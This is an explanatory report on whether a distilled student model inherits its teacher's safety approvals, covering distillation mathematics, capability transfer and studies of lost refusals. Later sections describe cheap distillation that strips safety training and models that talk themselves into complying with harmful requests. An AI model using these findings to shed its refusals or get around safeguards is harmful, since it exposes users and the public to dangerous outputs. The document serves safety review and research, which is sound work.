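# Whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's approvals and safety evaluations

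## What distillation is and what an approval covers

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model from a large, expensive one. If the large model has already passed a safety review, they would like to rely on that review when they release the small one.

Google did roughly this in July 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model for high-volume work such as translation and classification. Google distils the models in the series that are Flash size and below, according to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had already tested the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and found that it reached none of the "critical capability levels", thresholds of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The laboratory reused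 those results for Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) argues that Flash-Lite is unlikely to reach the thresholds because it is less capable than Pro, which did not reach them.

Google DeepMind did test Flash-Lite itself for ordinary harmful content, including hate speech, dangerous advice and other breaches of its content policies. On the automated text test, Flash-Lite's violation rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, and 3.7 points higher when it reasoned before answering. No test of Pro would have revealed this increase, though staff who read the flagged answers judged nearly all of them to be false positives or not egregious.

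An approval here is any decision that allows a model to be released or used, whether it is a licence, a certificate, a regulatory clearance or filing, or a developer's internal sign-off. The evidence indicates that a teacher's approval does not by itself cover the student. The teacher's results on dangerous capabilities can give a rough upper limit for a student that is plainly weaker. Its results on refusing harmful requests are a poor guide to whether the student will refuse, and protections outside the model do not carry over unless someone installs them again. The teacher's review can therefore shorten the student's, but the student still needs some tests of its own.

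### What the teacher hands over

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Pre-training sets the weights by having the model predict an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them with a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

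In distillation, some or all of the student's training examples come from the teacher, and these examples vary in how much information they contain. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph labeled "cat". A teacher might assign 72% to cat, 20% to fox, 6% to dog and 2% to rabbit, and a student trained on those four numbers learns that this cat looks rather like a fox, which it could not learn from the label alone. Language models produce the same kind of probabilities over possible next tokens, and Google trains its smaller Gemini models on an abbreviated version of them. Other developers use only the teacher's written answers, or the answers together with reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, as OpenAI's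 *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out, so they are especially useful for training another model.

*Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's internal states, from black-box distillation, in which the developer sees only the teacher's inputs and outputs. A company that distils its own model can use either method, but an outsider who pays for answers over the internet can use only black-box distillation.

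The student's starting weights may matter more for approvals than the form of its training data. *Compression Through a Context Lens* (2026), a study of Arabic legal models, trained its students on the teacher's written answers. This method doesn't require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, so they can come from different model families. Such a student may begin as another company's pre-trained model, and it contains none of the teacher's weights.

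The student also does not have to be smaller than the teacher. Fang and colleagues describe distillation as a method that began as compression and has become a general way for one model to guide the training of another. Google DeepMind's argument for Flash-Lite depends on the small model being weaker, which distillation does not guarantee.

### Quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning

Distillation is easy to confuse with other ways of making a model smaller or different. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, much like rounding 0.7313 to 0.73. Pruning removes some of the weights, sometimes whole layers. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training a model on new examples.

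All three edit an existing model, so a reviewer can compare the edited version with the approved one and ask what changed. The change may still do harm. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed Polish language model, reports that abruptly removing weights and layers damages the model's internal representations. If a student started from unrelated weights, a reviewer has no such edits to examine and can only compare its behaviour with the teacher's.

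Training a student on a teacher's written answers uses the same procedure as ordinary fine-tuning, except that another model wrote the examples. The student is then both a fine-tuned version of its starting model and a distilled version of its teacher. If both of those models have approvals, it is not obvious which approval the student would inherit, or why it should inherit either.

Bielik-Minitron-7B is a pruned version of a larger model. Its developers used distillation to repair the damage from pruning, with the unpruned original as the teacher. The student started from the teacher's surviving weights and learned only from the teacher's output probabilities. This is about as close as a distilled student gets to its teacher, so the case for relying on the teacher's review is presumably stronger here than for a student from a different model family, though how much stronger would have to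 be measured.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

"Safe" covers several properties of a model, and a student can inherit each one independently of the others. Capability is what a model can do when someone pushes it hard. Propensity is what it tends to do when a user asks in the normal way or leaves it alone. A model that could write working malware but declines every request for it has the capability but not the propensity. Evaluators measuring capability therefore try to get around the model's tendency to refuse, while those measuring propensity leave it in place.

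Developers influence a model's behavior through safety training and external safeguards. Safety training changes the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests and behaves as intended. External safeguards operate outside the weights and include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for misuse. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes both. xAI included demonstrations of correct refusals in the training. For API customers, it also puts a fixed reminder of the safety policy before each conversation and filters the input. The card reports separate results for abuse potential, concerning propensities, and dual-use capabilities, which are skills that serve both harmless and harmful ends.

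Grok 4 Fast's input filter is not part of the model, so a student trained on the model's answers would have no input filter until its own developer built one. Whether the student would refuse anything is harder to predict. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* that models distilled for coding ability gain that ability but learn "little, if any, of the safety training of their source models". OpenAI also writes that a second model can pick up advanced capabilities without the safeguards.

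Both organisations are writing about adversarial distillation, in which an outsider copies a model covertly and usually against its terms of use. Both also have a commercial reason to discourage copying, and the Forum's brief contains no measurements. A developer that distils its own model, by contrast, can put refusals into the training data, repeat the safety training on the student and place the same classifiers in front of it. Whether the student ends up with the teacher's protections depends a good deal on what the developer chose to do, so a reviewer would have to ask what was done.

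### What a review attaches to

A review covers a particular version of a model. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the safety document for a small reasoning model of early 2025, lists two checkpoints (saved states of the weights), one near-final and one launched. They shared a base model and differed by small improvements late in training. OpenAI ran most of its evaluations on the launched checkpoint. It carried over the near-final checkpoint's results from red teaming (attempts by people to provoke harmful behaviour) and from two persuasion tests with human participants, after deciding that the risk recommendations drawn from them remained valid. If two checkpoints this similar need an explicit decision about which results still hold, a student with different weights needs one at least as much.

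Reviewers also assume that certain safeguards are in place. With *GPT-5.1*, a successor to its GPT-5 models, OpenAI described the safeguards as largely the same and referred readers to the earlier document, but it published new baseline safety measurements for the new versions. OpenAI could reuse the description of the safeguards because it was still operating them. A student that runs on a customer's phone, out of reach of the developer's classifiers and account checks, would need a different description.

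The intended use can also change from one model to the next. Google DeepMind described Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025 as a model for high-volume tasks like translation and classification. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) added agentic workflows, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools with little supervision. A test of whether a model writes hateful text covers a good part of what can go wrong in translation, but much less of what can go wrong when a model operates a computer.

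Finally, someone has to be responsible for the model. When Google distils its own model, it can hand over the test records, fix faults and withdraw the product. But developers often distil other companies' models. According to *The distillation panic*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, the chipmaker Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models in large part from Chinese models with public weights, and the research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. A student with teachers from several companies has no single review to inherit. Its developer may never have seen the teachers' full test results, and the teachers' developers have promised nothing about the student.

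### Why developers distil, and what a second review costs

Developers distil models mainly because a smaller model costs less to run, answers faster, can fit on a device such as a phone and can be shaped for one kind of task. The Frontier Model Forum lists all of these as benefits of authorised distillation, meaning distillation within a company or under a permissive licence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models with public weights. It also notes that some developers, including OpenAI, sell distillation tools to business customers. One reviewed teacher can therefore have many students, many of them made by people who have never carried out a safety review.

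Testing every student from scratch costs money. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports the cost of running three leading models through software-engineering benchmarks, in which a model works through each task over many steps. One pass of SWE-bench Verified, among the cheaper ones per task, cost several hundred dollars. One pass of SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of the three models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. A team still adjusting its system pays again after each change. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that overall benchmarking costs are rising even though the price of a given level of performance is falling, and warns that such costs make independent testing unaffordable for small academic groups.

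These figures come from tests of ability, and a safety review includes other things as well. A few thousand dollars is also very little for a company like Google, and a small model is cheaper to test for the same reason that it is cheaper to use. People are probably the larger expense. Google DeepMind says the Flash-Lite review involved specialist red teams, evaluators from outside the development team and an internal council that made the release decision. OpenAI's handling of its two o3-mini checkpoints also suggests this, since it carried over the results that had required human testers or participants and ran everything else on the final version.

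### Three meanings of "inherits"

The statement that a student inherits its teacher's approval can mean at least three things:

- The approval covers the student in law. The wording of the statute, licence or certificate settles this, including how it defines a model. Two models with identical test results might still need two approvals, and a loosely worded licence might cover a student that nobody has tested.
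- The teacher's test results predict the student's. This is an empirical claim, and it needs separate support for each property. It could hold for knowledge of chemistry and fail for refusals.
- The teacher's results shorten the student's review. Here the student does get a review, and the reviewer skips or reduces some tests because of what the teacher's tests found.

People easily confuse predicting a student model's test results from its teacher's, giving the student a shorter review, and treating the student as legally covered by the teacher's approval. A shorter review normally depends on a prediction, because there is little reason to skip a test unless its result seems predictable. But even a good prediction doesn't give anyone a legal right to skip any part of the review, and legal coverage isn't evidence that the student is safe.

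Google DeepMind predicted that Flash-Lite would stay below the thresholds that Pro stayed below, and used that prediction to shorten an internal review. The prediction is modest because it can hold even if Flash-Lite does not behave like Pro. The argument does not depend on distillation, and the card does not identify Pro as the teacher, so the same reasoning would apply to any two models if one were clearly weaker. Google DeepMind has used this reasoning since, for example in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which describes the smaller model as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro without mentioning distillation.

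The argument therefore depends on the phrase "less capable", which summarises many different skills. Flash-Lite's scores show that a model can be better than another at one skill and worse at a different one. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 49.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 29.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model of the previous generation. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 10.7% against the older model's 29.9%. A student could likewise be weaker than its teacher on average but match or beat it in one narrow field, and a dangerous-capability threshold applies to a narrow field. Google DeepMind was more specific about Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, saying that its assessments had found no material gain over the reviewed Gemini 3.1 Pro in the domains that its safety framework covers.

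## How capability passes from teacher to student

Google DeepMind's argument for Flash-Lite relied on the small model being weaker than the model the company had reviewed. How training transfers ability from a teacher to a distilled student determines whether the student is weaker, and at which tasks.

Developers mostly pass capability from teacher to student in one of three ways. They train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, train it to imitate text the teacher has written, or let the student write and have the teacher score the result. Each method has its own loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. Training gradually reduces this number.

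### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation goes back at least to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team trained a small classifier on a larger one's labels, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and usual form.

A classifier for handwritten digits first computes a raw score, or logit, for each digit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

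```
q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the logit for digit i, q_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose a teacher model receives an image of a handwritten 2 and computes logits of 4 for "2", 2 for "3" and 0 for "7" (this example ignores the other digits).

| Digit | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
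|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The probabilities show that this 2 resembles a 3, which the label does not. At temperature 1, the two wrong digits together have only about 13% of the probability, so they have little influence on the training. At temperature 2, they have a third of the probability.

A student might recognise the 2 but have the resemblances backwards, with logits of 4, 0 and 2. Measured against the plain label, its loss is 0.14, the same as for a student that reproduces the teacher perfectly, so the label alone doesn't distinguish them. Measured against the teacher's probabilities, its loss is higher than the perfect student's by 0.20 at temperature 1 and, after the standard scaling, by 0.62 at temperature 2, so the higher temperature roughly triples the penalty for getting the resemblances wrong.

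The full loss combines both kinds of target:

```
L = α · CE(label, q at T=1) + (1 − α) · T² · CE(p at T, q at T)
```

CE stands for cross-entropy, −Σ p_i ln q_i, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the target p. α sets the weight of the true labels, and Hinton and his co-authors generally got the best results when it was low. A higher temperature weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying by T² corrects for this.

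For a small student, a very high temperature can be worse than a moderate one. It trains the student to match the teacher's scores even for very improbable answers, and a small network has little capacity to spare for them. Hinton and colleagues found that temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for a network with 30 units per layer, whereas all temperatures above 8 gave similar results for networks with 300 or more.

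"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports preliminary experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74 errors, gaining nearly all of the large network's advantage.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits included how much each image looked like a 3. Most of the mistakes came from a single number in the network that made it answer "3" too rarely. After the researchers raised that number, the student got 98.6% of the threes right.

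Recognising digits is very different from planning a cyberattack, but the experiment is still a warning to developers. When a student is trained to match its teacher's probabilities, leaving a dangerous subject out of the distillation data doesn't ensure that the student won't learn it. A weak first test result doesn't rule out the ability either, if a small adjustment can bring it out.

### Imitating the teacher's text

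A language model makes a choice much like the digit classifier's at every token, but from a whole vocabulary. Developers can therefore apply the same loss at each position in a text and average the results. To save computation, they often keep only the teacher's most probable tokens. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, match the student to the K most probable tokens individually and treat all the others as a single group.

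Someone who can see only the teacher's text has to use a simpler loss:

```
L = − Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))     where the teacher wrote y
```

The student reads the prompt x and the teacher's answer up to some point, and training raises the probability q that the student gives to the teacher's next token y_t. The answer y may include a reasoning trace. This is ordinary fine-tuning, which treats whichever token the teacher happened to write as the only right one, so a single answer provides much less information than the teacher's full probabilities. Over very many answers, though, training on answers moves the student towards the same probabilities as training on the full probabilities would, because a teacher that writes "3" a quarter of the time will write "3" in about a quarter of its examples.

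The place they pull it towards is the one that minimises the forward KL divergence. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it comes out differently depending on which distribution does the averaging:

```
forward KL = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)     averaged over what the teacher would write
reverse KL = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)     averaged over what the student would write
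```

Forward KL is large when the student gives very low probability to text the teacher often produces, while reverse KL is large when the student often produces text the teacher gives very low probability to. The choice between them matters only when the student can't match the teacher exactly, because an exact match makes both zero.

Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and a bad one, C, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. One limited student gives each answer a probability of one third, while another gives 0.98 to A and 0.01 to each of the others. Forward KL is 0.32 for the first student and 1.58 for the second, so it strongly favours the first, even though that student gives the bad answer a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.68 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so it slightly favours the second, which almost never gives answer B. The choice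 between forward and reverse KL in the training code can therefore give a student behaviour that its teacher hardly ever showed, or remove behaviour that its teacher showed about half the time.

### Scoring what the student writes

Imitation can also leave the student unable to recover from its own mistakes. During training the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it is in a situation that the teacher's correct proofs never covered.

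On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. The teacher reads what the student has written and computes, at each position, the probabilities that it would itself have given to the next token. A common form of the loss is the reverse KL, added up over the text:

```
L = average over y written by the student of  Σ_t KL( q_t ‖ p_t )
```

Here q_t and p_t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token at position t, given the student's text so far. The student gets a correction at every token, including the tokens just after its own mistakes.

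Some researchers instead combine student-written text with forward KL. The label "on-policy" is not always reliable. Guo and colleagues' algorithm, for example, has "on-policy" in its title but trains on a fixed set of examples with forward KL, so by the usual definition it is ordinary probability matching. A reviewer who wants to know what a student learned from would do better to check who wrote the training text.

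On-policy distillation in this form requires the teacher's token probabilities, so it suits developers who have the teacher's weights. A looser version requires only the teacher's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers sending the same prompts to the student and teacher and using the responses in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers). It also describes teachers that explain in detail how they grade an answer. The Forum is concerned about misuse but notes that the same methods have benign uses.

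### Why the student is not a copy

Hinton's small digit network made almost as few errors as its teacher, but not necessarily the same ones. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured generalisation and fidelity separately. Generalisation is how well the student does on new inputs, and fidelity is how closely it matches the teacher's predictions, right or wrong. Their simplest measure of fidelity was agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher choose the same answer.

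On an easy task, classifying digits, a very small student learned to give the same answer as a teacher of identical design on more than 99% of test images, once the researchers had given it enough extra training images. Agreement was lower with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. It stayed below 80% on test images even when the student and teacher had the same design. When the teacher was five networks combined, the best of many training recipes reached only 86% agreement.

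Some of the agreement between student and teacher had little to do with distillation. Two unrelated classifiers that are right 75% and 95% of the time must both be right, and so agree, on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and his co-authors checked for this by training students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

Limited capacity can't explain the mismatch in these results, because the students were often as large as their teachers and making them larger hardly helped. It must be part of the explanation, though, for a student a hundredth of its teacher's size. Another possible explanation is coverage, since two models can agree on all the training examples and still differ on other inputs. More varied training images helped somewhat, but Stanton and colleagues got nearly as much improvement from raising the temperature,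 which brought the simplest recipe to 84.5%.

They found that the main cause was the training process, since the student often failed to match the teacher even on the examples it was training on. A smaller network agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000 passes, far more than anyone would normally run.

Starting weights strongly affected how often students agreed with the teacher, but only past a threshold. The researchers started students from blends of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. When the teacher's share was a quarter or less, the student settled into a different solution and often disagreed with the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Giving the student the same random starting weights as the teacher made no difference. Agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for students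 with unrelated starting weights.

These were small image classifiers, although the researchers also saw low fidelity in a test with film reviews. Today's language-model students usually start from a pre-trained model, which may make matching easier. Still, based on the blending experiment, reviewers could expect a student like Bielik-Minitron-7B, which began with the weights left after its teacher was pruned, to resemble its teacher more than a student that began as another company's model. The resemblance still needs checking, because pruning also changes the weights, and nobody knows where the sudden change would occur for a large language model.

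### How the student improves with its teacher

The most systematic measurements for language models come from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Apple. The group trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will predict new text. The formula uses the student's size, the amount of text it trains on, and the teacher's own prediction error. The teacher's size affects the result only through that error.

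A better teacher generally produces a better student, until the teacher becomes too strong for the student to follow. Further improvements in the teacher then make the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. A teacher's test score can therefore rise from one version to the next while its students' scores fall.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, as long as the amount of student training stays below a limit that grows with the student's size. With enough data and computation, ordinary training catches up. So distillation is largely a way to reach a given level of ability with less data and computation, and on this evidence it doesn't raise a model above what its size would otherwise allow. This gives some reason to expect small students to stay well below large teachers, but the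 formula predicts only average performance on text, not skill in any one field.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students and their successors

Early reports of successful distillation tended to give one overall figure for performance. Techzine cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that was 40% smaller than its teacher and kept 97% of the teacher's performance. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 show how much information a single figure can leave out.

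In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six students built on smaller Qwen and Llama models. According to DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained the students without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 of reasoning written out step by step. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on AIME 2024 (a difficult American mathematics competition), MATH-500 (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). It includes GPT-4o, then a leading general model without extended reasoning, for comparison.

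| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but only about 70% on the other two tests. The smallest student, which can run on a phone, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME and a good deal lower on science questions. Ranking these two models by general ability would put GPT-4o far ahead and so give the wrong order for competition mathematics. Distillation on traces is good at producing narrow strengths like this, which a general description of a student as "less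 capable" can leave out.

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version, so learning from a strong teacher's traces helped much more than trial and error. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a later paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that comparisons of the two techniques conflict and that developers increasingly use both in sequence.

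On-policy distillation has since improved on plain imitation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares two ways of further training an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teacher-generated text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. A student of this size thus came close to the score that the full DeepSeek-R1 had achieved a few months earlier, although the two companies' test procedures may differ somewhat.

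### OpenAI's study of cyber capability

Mathematics is a convenient subject because its answers are easy to check. OpenAI studied whether dangerous skills pass from teacher to student in the same way, in an internal study that it described in November 2026. It worried that the training data could look harmless. A model that helps users program and defend their systems produces a lot of ordinary, useful text, and a student trained on that text might learn skills that also help an attacker.

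OpenAI started every training run from the same pre-trained student model, so that differences in the results would come from the training data. The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version of the student trained on the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning, and its interactions with tools, which are what a user would normally see. The other trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then compared the students on cybersecurity benchmarks, first after fine-tuning and again after further reinforcement learning.

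After fine-tuning, the student that had seen the exact traces usually did better than the one that had seen only summaries. After the reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computation tested for working out its answers, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports. With less computation, the student that had seen only summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions the lead at higher computation budgets but not the reversal at lower ones. OpenAI concluded that keeping exact traces private can limit the transfer of cyber capability.

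The reversal weakens that conclusion, since hiding the traces seems to have helped only under some conditions. Neither press account gives scores, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was in either direction. Because the study compares two students with each other, it measures what exact traces add to the visible text, but not how much cyber skill both students gained from the visible text alone or how close either came to the teacher.

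The reversal may be the most useful finding for a safety review. Which student looked more capable depended on how much computation the testers allowed. If a developer tests a student on a small compute budget, finds it weaker than a reviewed model and skips the remaining tests, the student may still outperform that model when a user gives it more computation. Evaluators who want to know the limits of what a student can do should include the largest compute budget that a determined user could obtain.

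### Whether a student can outperform its teacher

If a student could not know more than its teacher, the students of a teacher that stayed below a danger threshold would stay below it too, and nobody would need to test them for it.

This is true of a perfect copy, but students aren't perfect copies. When Stanton's students had the same design as a single teacher and a limited set of training images, they scored higher than the teacher on new photographs. With more images, they agreed with the teacher more closely and lost some of their advantage. The researchers point out that a student can only outperform its teacher by failing to match it, and in these cases the mismatches happened to improve the students' scores.

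A language-model student can also outperform its teacher for less accidental reasons, the most important probably being what it already knew. Guo and colleagues experimented with an approved model that an attacker had fine-tuned both to write database queries and to comply with harmful requests. They tried to repair it by distillation, using two teachers, the approved original and the attacked model itself. In one comparison, the original Llama-2 model scored zero on the database test, and the repaired student scored 0.607 out of 1. The student's skill came from its starting weights and from the attacked model. The test gave credit only for exact matches, so the zero may understate what the original could do, but the approved model's score clearly did not limit the student's.

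Selecting the training data can have a similar effect. DeepSeek had its model attempt each reasoning problem several times and kept only correct answers for the training set. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 60% of its attempts, a student trained on the successful attempts learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. Reinforcement learning after distillation can improve the student further, because it rewards success rather than imitation of the teacher. A developer that uses several teachers, as Ai2 did for its Olmo models, may give the student a combination of strengths that no single teacher had.

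However, a student usually does not surpass a teacher that is much stronger than it. Every DeepSeek student in the table scored below R1 on all three tests. Hinton and colleagues distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one. It correctly classified 60.8% of short stretches of sound, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for an ordinary network of the same size. In Stanton's experiments, students of a team of networks were also clearly less accurate than the team.

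A teacher's capability score is a reasonable forecast of the most a much smaller student will achieve, provided the student learned only from that teacher and had no further training. But it doesn't guarantee that the student will score no higher, and this matters more when the teacher scored just below the threshold for concern. For example, a developer might set that threshold at 60% on a cyber test. A student that unexpectedly beats its teacher by five points would cross the threshold if the teacher scored 57%, but would remain far below it if the teacher scored 20%.

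The teacher's score also has to accurately measure its capability. If the teacher refused some of the test questions, its score is too low to serve as an upper bound for a student that refuses less. The developer has to establish that the student is weaker in the field the threshold concerns, which means running at least some of that field's tests on the student.

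## Why refusals and safety training often do not pass to the student

A student can easily become less safe than its teacher, whatever the teacher's size, though it rarely becomes more capable than a much larger one. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, used Meditron-7B, a medical language model, as the teacher and Llama-3 8B, a general model from Meta, as the student. They asked the teacher 48,000 medical questions from public datasets and trained the student on 25,000 of its answers, at a cost of about $12. They then gave the models 50 handwritten harmful requests on subjects like self-harm and drug misuse. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, the teacher to 66%, and Llama-3 without the extra training to 46%.

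With only 50 requests, each of these percentages could be off by 10 points or more. Meditron was also hardly safe, since it failed two-thirds of the test. Still, the student did worse than both of the models it came from, so a reviewer who had seen both sets of results and assumed the student would match the worse one would have overestimated its safety.

### Task data contains few refusals

A developer who wants a student for medicine or programming collects questions about those subjects, and the teacher answers nearly all of them. The imitation loss is computed only on these examples, so if none of them is a harmful request, the loss doesn't measure whether the student refuses such requests. Two students could have the same loss even if one refused every harmful request and the other fulfilled every one.

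Selecting the best answers makes refusals even rarer. A filter like DeepSeek's, which kept only correct answers, removes any refusals along with the mistakes.

How the student responds to a harmful request depends heavily on its starting weights. A model fresh from pre-training has had no safety training, and training it on a teacher's programming answers doesn't provide any. A model already trained to follow instructions usually refuses some harmful requests before distillation begins. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes how some traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them, but a developer can't count on refusals passing that way.

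### Harmless training wears away the student's own refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that training on harmless data often does not preserve a student's existing refusals of harmful requests. They distilled three larger models into smaller ones from the same families, all six of which already had safety training. The data was Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The students learned partly from those answers and partly from their teachers' token probabilities.

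The researchers trained two versions of each student, one on text with the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and one on the same text without the markers. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on two collections of harmful requests. All tests used the chat template, as a real product would.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, without chat template | After, with chat template |
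|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Every student became less safe when it trained with the chat template. Gemma went from fulfilling about one in six SORRY-Bench requests to fulfilling half. The students also got better at following ordinary instructions, and they improved most with the chat template, so a developer who measured only usefulness would have picked the less safe version. Llama lost the most safety on HarmBench but the least on SORRY-Bench, so which student was the most fragile depends on the test.

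Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher one format and the student the other. When both used the chat template, the Llama student's HarmBench rate rose to 39.8%. When only the student used it, the rate was 13.4%, barely above where it started. They concluded that the student's format causes most of the safety loss, but the large losses seem to need the same format on both sides. The experiment doesn't establish why.

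Harmless examples can probably do this because safety training is often shallow. Guo and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model generally goes on to refuse after opening with an apology and to help after opening with "Sure".

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time when a request is harmful and 1% of the time when it is harmless. Training on thousands of helpful examples then lowers its logit for refusing, relative to its logit for helping, by 3 on every request. Its refusal rate drops to 49% on harmful requests and 0.05% on harmless ones, and nobody would notice the Second change. Real training wouldn't shift every request by the same amount, but the example shows how a student can lose about half its refusals of harmful requests while still passing tests of ordinary usefulness.

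Reasoning traces seem to do more harm than plain answers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports fine-tuning each of three pre-trained models, two from the Qwen family and one InternLM model, on a set of mathematics problems, once with long reasoning traces and once with only the final solutions. The traces raised the attack success rate substantially on all three models, and the solutions alone raised it much less. Both datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the mathematics itself can't explain the difference.

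The researchers also compared answers to the same harmful requests before and after training. Before training, the models often refused in one sentence. Afterwards, they opened with warnings, gave reasons to comply, such as that the information was for educational purposes, and then provided the harmful details with caveats. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the same pattern in s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. As that model wrote its trace, an internal measure of how harmful it judged the request to be fell, and a measure of its readiness to comply rose. This is a problem for developers because traces are also the most useful material for teaching a student to reason.

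The amount of training and the novelty of the data also matter. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that attack success rates kept rising as fine-tuning went on, dramatically with harmful data and more mildly with mathematics and code. As a control, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on their own answers to the training questions rather than on new answers. Safety improved slightly at first and ended only a little worse than it began, far better than after training on the new answers. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, might therefore weaken refusals less than imitating the teacher's text does, but this is a guess because the control involved no teacher.

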